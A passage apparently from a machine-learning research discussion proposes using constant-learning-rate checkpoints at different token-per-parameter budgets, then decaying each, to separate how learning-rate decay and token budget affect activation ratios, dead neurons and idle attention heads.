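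Wilam proposes isolating the effect of the learning rate by training one model twice on the same text, once with a constant rate and once with a decaying one. It would take less compute to start from the constant-rate checkpoints that Luo and colleagues' schedule produces. Researchers could take one checkpoint at 20 tokens per parameter and another at several hundred, lower the learning rate of each over a few billion more tokens of the same data mixture, and measure activation ratios, dead neurons and idle heads before and after. The changes within each run would show the effect of the decay, and comparing the two finished models would show the effect of the token budget.
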